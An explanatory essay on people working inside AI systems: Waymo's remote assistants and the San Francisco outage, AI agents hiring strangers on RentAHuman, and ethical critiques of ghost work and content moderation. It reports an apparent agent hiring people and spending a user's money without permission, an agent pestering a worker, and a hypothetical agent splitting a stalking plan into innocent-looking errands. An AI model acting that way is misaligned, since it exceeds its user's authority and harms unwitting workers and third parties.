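Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. The typical one-way transmission delay was 150 milliseconds from the American centres and 250 from abroad. The difference of a tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds an assistant needs to look at the scene and reply.

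The fleet has grown since. The 2,895 cars in the new federal inquiry are nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet, according to St-Pierre, which implies a total of about 3,900 or 4,000. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo served six US cities in February and 15 by August. Waymo has not published a newer number of assistants. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, which would require about 470 assistants on duty at February's ratio.

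Waymo expects to need fewer assistants per car as its software improves, but how many fewer depends on how often the cars need help.

### What Markey's inquiry found

On February 3, 2026, Senator Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how often their vehicles used remote assistance and how often the assistant's input changed the driving plan. The companies were Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None gave the frequency. May Mobility said such numbers could be misleading because companies don't measure them in a standard way. Waymo called them trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests was not material to judging its software.

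Waymo's letter stated that better software had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile. The letter gave no starting figure, so the rate could have fallen from ten requests per mile to five, or from one per hundred miles to one per two hundred. Total requests can also rise while the rate falls. If the cars drive twice as far and send a third fewer requests per mile, assistants receive a third more requests.

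Motional's figures don't settle the question either. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Motional credits better software for steering around them, which is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

Waymo's staffing sets a rough upper limit on how much help its cars receive. Having 70 assistants on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars drive more than 4 million miles and provide more than 400,000 rides in that time, so assistants can spend at most about 10.6 seconds per mile, or 106 seconds per ride. On average, the cars can therefore receive no more than about one answer per mile if each answer takes 10 seconds, or one every three miles if each takes 30 seconds.

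The true number must be lower, because assistants also wait for requests and some deal with collisions, police and towing. The limit doesn't apply to questions that the cars resolve before anyone answers, so it doesn't show whether a car typically gets help several times per ride or only once in many rides.

Waymo has too few assistants for them to be secretly driving the cars. If the cars average 20 miles per hour, about 1,200 of them are moving at a typical moment, or 17 for each assistant. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that found Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 1.5 workers per car, who stepped in every few kilometres. The two ratios may not count the same jobs, but the gap is very large.

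Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. A count of requests alone would be hard to interpret, though, because it would include questions about dirty seats as well as questions about school buses. It would be more useful to know how often an answer changed what the car did, and how often that answer was wrong. Markey also asked the companies to describe incidents that assistance had contributed to. Motional replied that it had none. Waymo, writing five weeks after the Austin incident, declined to share such information in a letter that might become public.

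The inquiry found large differences in how companies use their remote assistants. Only Waymo had assistants overseas, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work for less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. The average transmission delays that companies disclosed ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Markey's office found no federal standard for assistants' location, licensing or working hours, or for transmission delays.

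### When many cars ask at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. During the outage, they sometimes also sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the junction for the answer.

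In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and the assistants fell behind. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

During those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. The total includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as at dark traffic lights. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At a hearing three weeks later, Waymo still had not disclosed the number of stops, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

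Even a temporary stop can do harm if the car blocks emergency vehicles. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times to report problems and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026. A city supervisor compared that wait with the 30-second limit in state law.

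A staff that copes easily on a normal day can fail like this because the cars' requests for help are no longer independent. Suppose that an average of 20 cars are getting help at any moment. If they request it for unrelated reasons, the number will almost never exceed 40 by chance, so 70 assistants are plenty. During a power cut, hundreds of cars need help for the same reason within the same hour. The problem resembles error correlation, except that the requests are correlated instead of the errors.

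Waits can grow long when questions arrive even slightly faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose 30 assistants are free to answer questions about dark traffic lights, and each answer takes 30 seconds. They can handle 60 questions a minute. If 55 arrive each minute, the cars wait only briefly. If 70 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach an assistant.

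The law professor Bryant Walker Smith suspected that poor handling of the queue could make such delays worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points to pictures of robotaxis blocking one another. An assistant who answers the oldest request first may help a car that still can't move because the car in front of it is also waiting for help. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with AI agents that rely on the same person.

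Smith also thinks a car can reasonably count as driving itself without human backup if it keeps moving safely or finds a suitable place to stop while it waits. If it just pauses in a traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks a lower level of automation may be the more accurate description.

Waymo has since changed when its cars ask remote assistants for help. A sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as having lost power, so one message replaces hundreds of separate answers. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This follows the logic of Saketos and colleagues'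 rule for long queues.

The change works only when Waymo has foreseen the cause. Guillaud reports that San Francisco had another robotaxi gridlock on July 4, 2026, when fireworks disrupted the cars and long traffic jams drained many of their batteries. An earthquake could be worse because it might block roads and cut mobile connections at the same time. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. More assistants would help only while the connections work, and most of the additional assistants would have little to do on a normal day.

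### Whether the answers train the software

At least one company, Motional, can use its assistants' work as training data. Motional wrote in its letter that driving paths reviewed by people can become "high-confidence training data", which should reduce the need for help across the fleet. Its assistants may therefore be components in training as well as at run time.

Waymo logs every interaction and uses recordings of real events to train new assistants, but its letter to Markey leaves unclear whether assistants' answers also train the driving software. Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product, which could mean training a model or just fixing a confusing screen.

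Training the software on the assistants' answers would make mistakes more harmful. Someone would have to check the answers first, or the "No" from Austin could train the software to ignore a bus's stop arms. Checking should be easier than answering, because a reviewer has more time and can see what happened next.

### Rules for remote assistance

US rules on remote assistance come mostly from the states and the industry. California sets training requirements for remote assistants, and a state law, AB 1777, governs how robotaxi companies work with emergency services. An industry group published voluntary guidance in 2023, and in 2025 Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its service against that guidance. Markey's office wants federal safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. After the July gridlock, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, urged members of Congress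 to regulate robotaxis.

Regulators have so far acted mainly on how the cars drive. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Days later it recalled its cars because of how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic, according to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A remote assistant could often interpret a police officer's signals, but only if the software detects that the car needs help.

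## AI agents that call on or hire people

Waymo's engineers decide in advance what kinds of questions a car can send and who may answer them. An AI agent with access to people can write its own requests. If it needs a photograph of a shop in Porto halfway through a job, for example, it can describe the task, choose someone to do it and pay them.

An agent can call on a person through the same mechanism it uses to search the web. A developer gives the language model a written list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. To check the weather in Porto, for example, the model writes the name of a weather service and "Porto" in a fixed format that ordinary software can recognise and pass on. Many developers describe their tools using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic published in 2024, so that different agents can use them.

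The tool at the other end can also be a person. An entry for one might look like this:

- Use: photographs shops, signs and public buildings in central Porto
- Price: €9 per visit, with a reply within three hours
- Limits: daylight only, no private property, no following people

The model can then compare a €9 photograph with a free web search that may be out of date. But it can overlook a price or a limit that exists only as text, so a careful developer would have the software block requests that break the rules. The model decides when to call on a person as it works, whereas with TurKit, the toolkit for Mechanical Turk, a programmer decided where the program would do so.

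### The Human Tool framework

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an entry for a person should describe their capabilities, information and authority. Capabilities are things the person does better than the AI, such as creative work or acting in the physical world. Information is what the person knows, including private facts and preferences. Authority covers which decisions need the person's approval and what information the AI may be given. In the sales report example, the time zone is information, while permission to send the report to a client would fall under authority.

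The agent keeps splitting a task until it can assign each part either to itself or to a person. It calls on the person when a part needs an ability, a fact or a permission that the agent lacks. Under the framework, the agent should first explain the goal, then guide the person through the choices and confirm the result, with some encouragement, humour and emoji along the way.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together often do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the stronger of the two. Tang and colleagues suspect this happens partly because people have to coordinate the work, so in their system the AI keeps track of the plan and the person answers questions.

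They tested Human Tool with 32 people and GPT-4o. Half of the participants planned a trip and half outlined a story. Each did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with a chatbot that used the same model and tools but let the person lead. A program checked whether the travel plans stayed within a budget and followed other rules, such as using real flight numbers and never repeating a restaurant. A language model scored the stories, and 20 people also compared them in pairs.

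| | Human Tool | Chatbot led by the person |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plans, percent correct | 86.7 | 72.7 |
| Stories, score from a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Stories, share of comparisons won | 61% | 37% |
| Stories, mental effort reported | 70.6 | 87.9 |

Mental effort also fell in travel planning, but that difference could be chance.

Tang and colleagues did not test the AI alone, so the experiment can't show whether their system avoids the loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found. GPT-4o might have planned the trips just as well without any help. The Human Tool version also guided people step by step. One participant said this gave them confidence in the plan, and some felt "carried along" by it. The gain may therefore come from better guidance as much as from asking at the right moments.

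Each agent could ask only its own user, so it chose when to ask but not whom, and nobody had to be hired. Tang and colleagues write that calling people tools doesn't reduce their authority, because the system still exists to serve them. That is a reasonable claim about someone planning their own trip, but it is harder to make about a stranger running an errand for somebody else's agent.

### One task on RentAHuman

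RentAHuman is a marketplace where AI agents can hire strangers. Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani built it with AI in a day and a half and launched it on February 1, 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. In his profile on startup investor Y Combinator's site, Liteplo says the aim is to turn humans into API endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests. Agents can connect through MCP or an API, and people can also post tasks through the website.

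One task, which Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, describes for the newspaper El País, was to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes. RentAHuman explains how a task like this goes from posting to payment:

1. The poster sets the task, the place, the budget and the proof required. In Porto, the pay was €9 and the proof was a video.
2. People apply, and the poster or the poster's agent picks one.
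3. The worker does the task and submits the proof.
4. The poster or agent compares the proof with the instructions.
5. If the proof is good enough, the poster approves it and the site releases the money, which it has been holding in escrow.

Somebody did the walk in Porto. The listing didn't explain what it was for.

### Many profiles, little paid work

RentAHuman counted more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026, most of them from its first weeks. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives 776,000 for July, so the count grew by only about 11,000 over the next five months.

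Many of the early profiles may not have belonged to separate people. *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Artificial Studio, summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. A researcher had downloaded 500,000 profiles in February and found that more than 400,000 were duplicates. Every profile showed zero bookings.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks that were publicly visible on February 20. The median pay was $25, and the median task had 29 applicants. Because one task can hire hundreds of people, for example to follow a social media account, the 303 tasks offered 12,049 places. The paper's breakdown by channel puts the share of places filled at 0.8%. (Its text also says that 97.4% of the tasks were at least partly filled, but this can't be right, since more than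 half were still open.)

Posters had marked 37 of the tasks as completed, but 35 of those had no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters often take the work without hiring anyone. One of them tested this by applying for a task, following an Instagram page as instructed and sending a screenshot. Nobody accepted the application or paid. A single test can't show how common this is, and some posters may have given up or paid someone outside the site.

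WIRED reporter Reece Rogers looked for work on RentAHuman for two days in February and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, Ars Technica, 2026). Liteplo claimed that the company had $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks. That is four cents for each of the 500,000 users he claimed at the time, and it was the company's income rather than the workers'.

By October there was some paid work. Someone earned $70 for standing in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The job came from an artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try out the site. El País judged RentAHuman's success "symbolic for now", which still seems fair. The site's home page gives the number of profiles but not the number of paid tasks.

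It's also unclear how many tasks come from agents. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, analysed 779 listings, of which 676 were labelled as posted by a human and 72 by an agent or bot. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents. The labels are poor evidence of who posted a task. In February, 300 of the 303 tasks were labelled "human", including all 99 that had arrived through MCP or the API. Those 99 did not necessarily come from agents, because a person can also post through an API. But one account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which is hard to do by hand.

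### Which of this work AI could take over

The site was founded on the idea that agents need people for physical action, such as inspecting a shop or collecting a parcel. But according to Pérez Colomé, only about half of the jobs require physical action, and in February more than nine in ten could be done remotely. One automated system hired people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Software that can hold a phone conversation could make that call, so such tasks will probably disappear first. Errands in scattered places should last longer, because even if a robot could do the walk in Porto, someone would have to own one nearby and rent it out for less than €9.

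People also sell their judgement through RentAHuman, which offers to find out which of several designs people prefer and to have them test apps. A model trained on enough of these choices could predict many of the answers, as a reward model does, so fewer people would be needed. But even an accurate prediction of what a customer would say couldn't replace the customer's permission to spend money.

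A third kind of work produces data for training other systems. HUMXN (2026) pays for plumbing, electrical work and other home services in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami, and uses the work as training data for AI and robots. Komando (2026) reports in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* that a staffing app better known for supplying cooks pays people to wear a camera while they do chores, because robots can't learn hand movements from the internet. If the training works, it will reduce demand for physical work and end the need for more recordings of the same chore, although companies may then pay for recordings of harder ones.

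Some posters mainly want the worker's identity. Eight of the February tasks were to create accounts on other services, in some cases up to 100 accounts. Another four were to pose as someone else, for instance in job interviews, at $60 an hour. Better AI may increase this demand, because website operators who want to keep agents out will ask for stronger proof that a user is human.

### Checking that the work was done

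An agent that hires someone to visit a shop can't see the shop itself, so it can't easily check the person's answer. It can ask for a photograph with a time and location attached, but people can edit those details, reuse an old picture or generate a new one with AI.

Hiring a second person to check the first can fail to expose a worker who guesses. Suppose an agent wants to know which shops in a directory still exist, and 95% of them do. A worker who stays home and always answers "yes" will be right 95% of the time and will rarely disagree with the honest workers. The agent could catch this worker by including some shops it knows have closed, as reCAPTCHA tested users with words it already knew. But the agent would have to pay for an extra visit for each test, while reCAPTCHA's tests cost almost nothing.

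Workers risk going unpaid. heise online's *Rent a human* points out that they receive money only once the agent is satisfied with their proof. Escrow doesn't protect someone who does the work while still applying for it, like the researcher who followed the Instagram page. Mehta and Deshkumar want the site to stop posters from closing a task after people have applied unless they pay or formally reject the applicants. Even then, an agent could reject good work, so workers would also need someone to appeal to.

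### Workers who don't know what a task is for

A worker on RentAHuman sees the instructions but often not who wrote them or why. The account that posted 20 tasks used three names, including "Claude". Even with an accurate label, the worker would know only whether the request came from software. Rogers applied to deliver flowers to Anthropic for $110 and was quickly accepted, but the delivery turned out to be a marketing stunt for an AI startup, according to Futurism's *Boss Moves*.

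An agent could also hire people for purposes much worse than marketing. The JURIST commentary gives the hypothetical example of someone who tells an agent to find out everything about a person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when somebody leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is parked outside a house at night. Each errand looks harmless, and none of the workers knows that they are helping to stalk someone. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that can hire people gains their physical abilities, so the harm it could do is no longer limited to computers.

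Mehta and Deshkumar classed 12 of the February tasks as gathering or checking information that could be misused. One required finding a named person in San Francisco and approaching them. Seven of the 12 were the calls to the library, which were probably innocent, but someone planning a crime could ask the same questions. The count is therefore weak evidence of how much harm was intended.

People did jobs without knowing their purpose before AI agents existed. Couriers don't know what is in most parcels, and participants in Ought's Mosaic experiments answered questions without seeing the problem those questions came from. But someone who organises a crime through people has to recruit each one, and any of them may become suspicious and refuse. An agent can write hundreds of small errands in minutes and send each to a different stranger, so that no other person sees the whole plan.

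Screening catches only the obvious cases. Seven simple rules, such as checking for requests to create accounts, flagged 52 of the 303 tasks with one false alarm. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling those same tasks, so they would probably do worse on new ones. Rules that examine one task at a time would also miss the stalker's errands. The model that plans the errands can detect the problem more easily because it has the goal, and it may refuse. In the survey tests, some commercial agents refused to pose as people, but Rilla and colleagues found cheap open ones that complied.

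### Agents that ask too often or too rarely

The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that when Rogers hesitated over the flower delivery, the agent sent ten messages within 24 hours and also emailed him. An agent should message a worker only when the answer is worth the interruption. But the interruption falls on the worker, and the agent can send another message with almost no effort. A marketplace could correct this by limiting the number of messages or charging for each one.

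Agents can also ask people too few questions. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents misread vague instructions and act on the wrong assumptions. It adds that researchers rarely measure the burden an agent places on the people who help it. A test that counts only finished tasks would therefore give the same score to an agent that asks one good question and one that asks twenty, if both finish.

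An agent may also hire a stranger without asking its user. An account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven of the February tasks, for software and design work, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar think the developer may not have known about them, though they can't rule out that a person was in control. In Tang and colleagues' terms, spending the user's money is a matter of authority, so the agent should get permission first.

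### The case for letting agents hire people

RentAHuman presents itself as a new way for people to earn money from their time, skills and local knowledge, wherever they live. An agent that needs a photograph from a town where no company would open an office can pay somebody there to take it. The JURIST commentary, though mostly critical, describes the idea as "genuinely useful" and does not call for shutting it down. For now, the number of applicants is much better evidence that people want such work than that the site can provide it.

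Zou and colleagues make a different argument for keeping people involved. People can clear up vague goals, correct an agent's false statements and take responsibility for the result, whereas an agent isn't legally responsible for anything. This is a good argument for systems like Human Tool, where the agent has to go back to its user for decisions, but it applies less well to a marketplace where an agent can write the task, choose the worker and judge the proof that the work was done. The worker there can turn down the job but has no say in the larger project it belongs to.

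Whether people can work from anywhere also depends on how the site pays them. Built In described payment in cryptocurrency when the site was new, but by July a JURIST writer found that it paid through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which many people in poor or sanctioned countries can't use. The writer signed up from Iran and learned during registration that paid tasks weren't available there.

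## Ethical objections to using people as components

The person who walked in circles outside Porto's city hall for €9 agreed to the price and could have ignored the listing, but the listing didn't say what the walk was for. Whether that makes the arrangement wrong depends partly on how much people need to know about a job before they can really agree to it.

### Using people merely as a means

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that people must always treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. By humanity he meant the capacity to reason and to choose one's own goals. The principle allows people to use each other as means, as long as they also treat each other as ends. For example, a passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, and the driver uses the passenger to earn money.

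One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. The lender cannot agree to this plan, because it works only if the lender doesn't know about it. Philosophers such as Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard have therefore treated the principle as a test of whether the other person could consent. Deception fails the test because it hides the real transaction, and coercion because it removes the chance to refuse.

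Critics worry that human computation makes it easy to treat people as components. In a 2006 talk, von Ahn described the hours people spend playing solitaire as "wasted human cycles", as if they were idle processor time. Mühlhoff (2019), in *Human-aided artificial intelligence*, quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's remark that Mechanical Turk "allows you to think of the people as software components", and adds that calling on workers through an API largely conceals the social consequences. This vocabulary does harm only if it leads designers to leave out things that a person needs and a program doesn't, such as a way to ask what a question means or to appeal a rejected answer.

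The usual reply is that all employment uses people, and that this is acceptable when workers consent, have their own reasons for taking the job and are free to leave. A remote assistant for driverless cars can meet all three conditions, since they know what the questions are for, want the wage and can resign.

The case is harder when a worker can't know the purpose of a task, as when the hypothetical stalker has an AI agent hire strangers for small errands. The worker who photographs a house agreed to do it, wanted the money and could have refused. But they would have refused if they had known the purpose, and the stalker's plan relies on their not knowing, just as the false promise relies on the lender's ignorance. The stalker therefore uses the worker merely as a means, however well the job pays.

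Not knowing the purpose doesn't always have this effect. Participants in Ought's Mosaic experiments never saw the original problem, but they knew the experiment worked this way. Patients in a drug trial agree not to learn whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. People can consent to not knowing the purpose if they know the rough range of possible purposes and have reason to trust whoever set it. The walker in Porto had much less information, because nobody could tell from the listing whether the task was a harmless stunt or a signal to somebody watching the square.

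A marketplace could reduce the problem by requiring anyone who posts a task to state who wants it done and why. Some would lie, but a false statement would at least give the worker grounds for a complaint.

### People who don't know they are contributing

Some human components don't know that they have a job at all. Mühlhoff describes five ways in which companies capture people's contributions to AI systems:

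| Method | Example | Why people take part |
|---|---|---|
| Games | The ESP Game | It is fun |
| "Trapping and tracking" | reCAPTCHA, or Google recording which search results people click | They want to reach something else |
| Social life | Tagging friends in Facebook photos | They want to stay in touch |
| Small financial incentives | Insurance discounts for wearing an activity tracker | They save money |
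| Crowdsourcing | Mechanical Turk | They earn money |

Only the people in the last row are openly doing a job. Someone who clicks a search result and quickly returns to the list shows Google that the page was probably not useful, and Mühlhoff thinks most users don't know they are contributing this way. A product may even exist to collect data. Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, said in 2017 that he frequently launched products for their data and made money from it through a different product.

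The complaint is strongest for reCAPTCHA, because visitors couldn't enter the website without doing the work. The lack of pay is the weaker part of the complaint, because no individual lost much. If the extra word took five seconds to type, each visitor gave away about 1.4 cents' worth of time at $10 an hour. Each of the 440 million words needed at least two people, so the total comes to about 1.2 million hours, or $12 million. The company received something valuable, but visitors also benefited from websites with less spam.

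A user who had typed such a word while opening a free Gmail account sued Google, accusing it of profiting from unpaid labour. A federal court in California dismissed the lawsuit in 2016. The judge was not persuaded that a few seconds of typing had harmed the user.

Failing to tell people is harder to defend, because telling them takes almost no effort. The original reCAPTCHA box carried the slogan "stop spam, read books", which gave visitors a hint. Later versions had people pick out objects in pictures and gave them less information about what their answers were for.

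Recording employees is more serious because it captures far more than one word. In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta had told its US staff it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications, and take occasional screenshots, to train AI agents. Meta confirmed the programme, saying that agents need real examples of how people use computers and that it would not use the data to assess employees' performance.

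Meta's employees at least know about the recording, and they receive a salary. An employer can also reasonably claim to own the documents that its staff produce. But someone hired to write software did not necessarily agree to show a machine how to do it, and a person who needs the job can't easily object. For this reason, European data protection authorities think employees can seldom freely consent to an employer's request.

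One person's consent also can't cover the effects on others. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that workers in Nairobi were labelling videos from Meta's camera glasses, including some that showed people undressing or in the bathroom. The owner of the glasses may have accepted the terms of use, but the other people in the room had not. The problem is less obvious in Mühlhoff's insurance example, where drivers who accept a discount for sharing their data help the insurer work out which other drivers to charge more.

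### Low pay and hidden work

Paid crowd workers have agreed to work, but the people who use their answers often don't know they exist. In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri report on five years of research among online workers in the United States and India. In one of their examples, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, and software can't match his new selfie to the photograph on file. The system sends both pictures to a worker in Hyderabad, who has a short time to decide whether they show the same man. If the worker says no, the driver can't work that day, though neither of them knows the other is involved.

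Gray and Suri found that much of the effort in such jobs is unpaid, including searching for tasks, trying to understand unclear instructions and learning which customers to avoid. Workers also share tips and pass on good tasks to one another, although the platforms treat them as unconnected individuals. Some lost their accounts without explanation, along with money they had already earned.

Unpaid time can turn a reasonable price per task into a very low wage. In 2018 Hara and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers on Mechanical Turk. The median worker earned about $2 an hour when time spent searching for tasks and doing work that customers rejected was counted, and only 4% earned more than the US minimum wage of $7.25. The average customer paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying customers posted far more tasks.

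The best reply is that people chose this work over their alternatives. Many of the workers Gray and Suri met valued setting their own hours, which matters a great deal to anyone caring for a child or a sick parent. Abolishing the work would take that option away. Gray and Suri want to improve the work instead, for example with benefits that don't depend on a single employer. The method doesn't require low pay either, since specialists who train language models can be well paid. But a job can be someone's best option and still pay unfairly, and workers with few alternatives have little power to bargain for more.

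### Harm from the work itself

Data labelers in Kenya did dangerous work for low pay. In January 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label text describing sexual abuse, torture, suicide and other violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that could keep such material out of ChatGPT. About three dozen workers in Nairobi took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Sama said that this rate had to cover all its costs, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

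Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. All four workers whom *TIME* interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of abuse. They could attend sessions with counsellors, but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early.

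Sama also employed people in Nairobi to moderate Facebook posts. One of them, Daniel Motaung, sued Sama and Facebook's parent, Meta, in 2022 over working conditions and the companies' response to an attempt to form a union. In 2023 more than 180 moderators brought a second case, saying that their dismissals were unlawful and that a new contractor had refused to hire them.

A psychiatrist later assessed 144 of the moderators in the second case and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them, according to medical reports filed with the court in December 2024. The symptoms were severe in about four fifths of them. The moderators had volunteered for the assessment as part of a lawsuit, and there was no comparison group, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators in general. They are still strong evidence that many people came out of the job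 seriously ill. Meta has said that it requires its contractors to provide counselling and to pay above the local industry standard.

In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no power over it and allowed both cases to proceed. The court did not decide whether Meta owes the moderators anything. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a similar claim by American moderators, without admitting wrongdoing.

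Someone has to look at this material, or every user may come across it. A filter trained on the work of a few dozen people can also spare many others from reading such text later. This is a good argument for doing the work, but it doesn't justify low pay or poor conditions, since it would be just as strong if the workers earned ten times as much, had shorter shifts and could refuse the worst material.

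Automation can reduce the number of people exposed while making the job worse for those who remain. Mühlhoff notes that moderators don't see a typical sample of what people post, because their queue consists largely of items that users have reported. Software that clears harmless posts raises the share of disturbing ones further. A moderator who reviews 500 posts a day would see 25 disturbing ones if they made up 5% of the queue, but 250 if the software raised their share to half. A company that automates part of the job would have to reduce how much each person reviews to keep their exposure from rising.

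### Blame without control

When a system fails, the last person to handle it is often the easiest to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator who had only limited control over the technology absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation.

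One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the surprised pilots put the plane into a stall. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that automation helped cause those mistakes by leaving pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returning control to them at the worst moment.

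The Uber test driver whose car killed a pedestrian in 2018 is a clearer example. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The driver was partly to blame for streaming a television show on a phone. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for failing to address how easily people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

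Chiodo and colleagues find that British and EU rules on human involvement focus on arrangements that may not achieve what lawmakers want, and that failures can lie outside the control of the person involved. They want the law to consider what each arrangement lets that person do before assigning responsibility, so that the person doesn't become a scapegoat. They also think that assigning legal responsibility unavoidably trades off against explaining technically how a system works, so no design would make every failure easy to judge.

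The Uber driver had less influence, in one respect, than the remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. The car had sent the assistant a real query, and the answer changed what it did. If the assistant answered without looking at the video, they deserve some of the blame. But they didn't choose the wording of the question, the quality of the picture or the number of requests in a shift. Above all, they didn't decide that a single "No" could send a correctly stopped car past a school bus.

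A company can predict that its assistants will give wrong answers even if it can't predict who will give them. Suppose assistants are right 99.9% of the time and each answers 500 questions in a shift. Each will then make one mistake every two shifts on average, however conscientious they are. Dismissing the person whose mistake led to an incident would barely change that rate. The company controls how much damage one mistake can do, so it should bear most of the responsibility for that damage.

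Some people defend human involvement because it leaves somebody to hold responsible. Berger and colleagues mention this as one reason for keeping experts in the process, since a person, unlike an algorithm, can answer legally and ethically for a decision. The argument works for a doctor who has the time and information to disagree with the software, but a person who lacks them only serves as somebody to blame.

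A rule in the European Union's Platform Work Directive could serve as a model. Platforms that use automated systems to manage workers must have people oversee those systems. The overseers must have the training and authority to overrule an automated decision, and the platform may not punish them for doing their job. The rule doesn't apply to Waymo's assistants, but it gives the people responsible for overseeing a system the power and protection that people in a moral crumple zone lack.

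### Losing a skill

People can also lose abilities while they work with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that began using AI during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel, at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after the doctors began using it.

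Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI afterwards. The plausible range for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors grew used to the AI's help and became less attentive without it.

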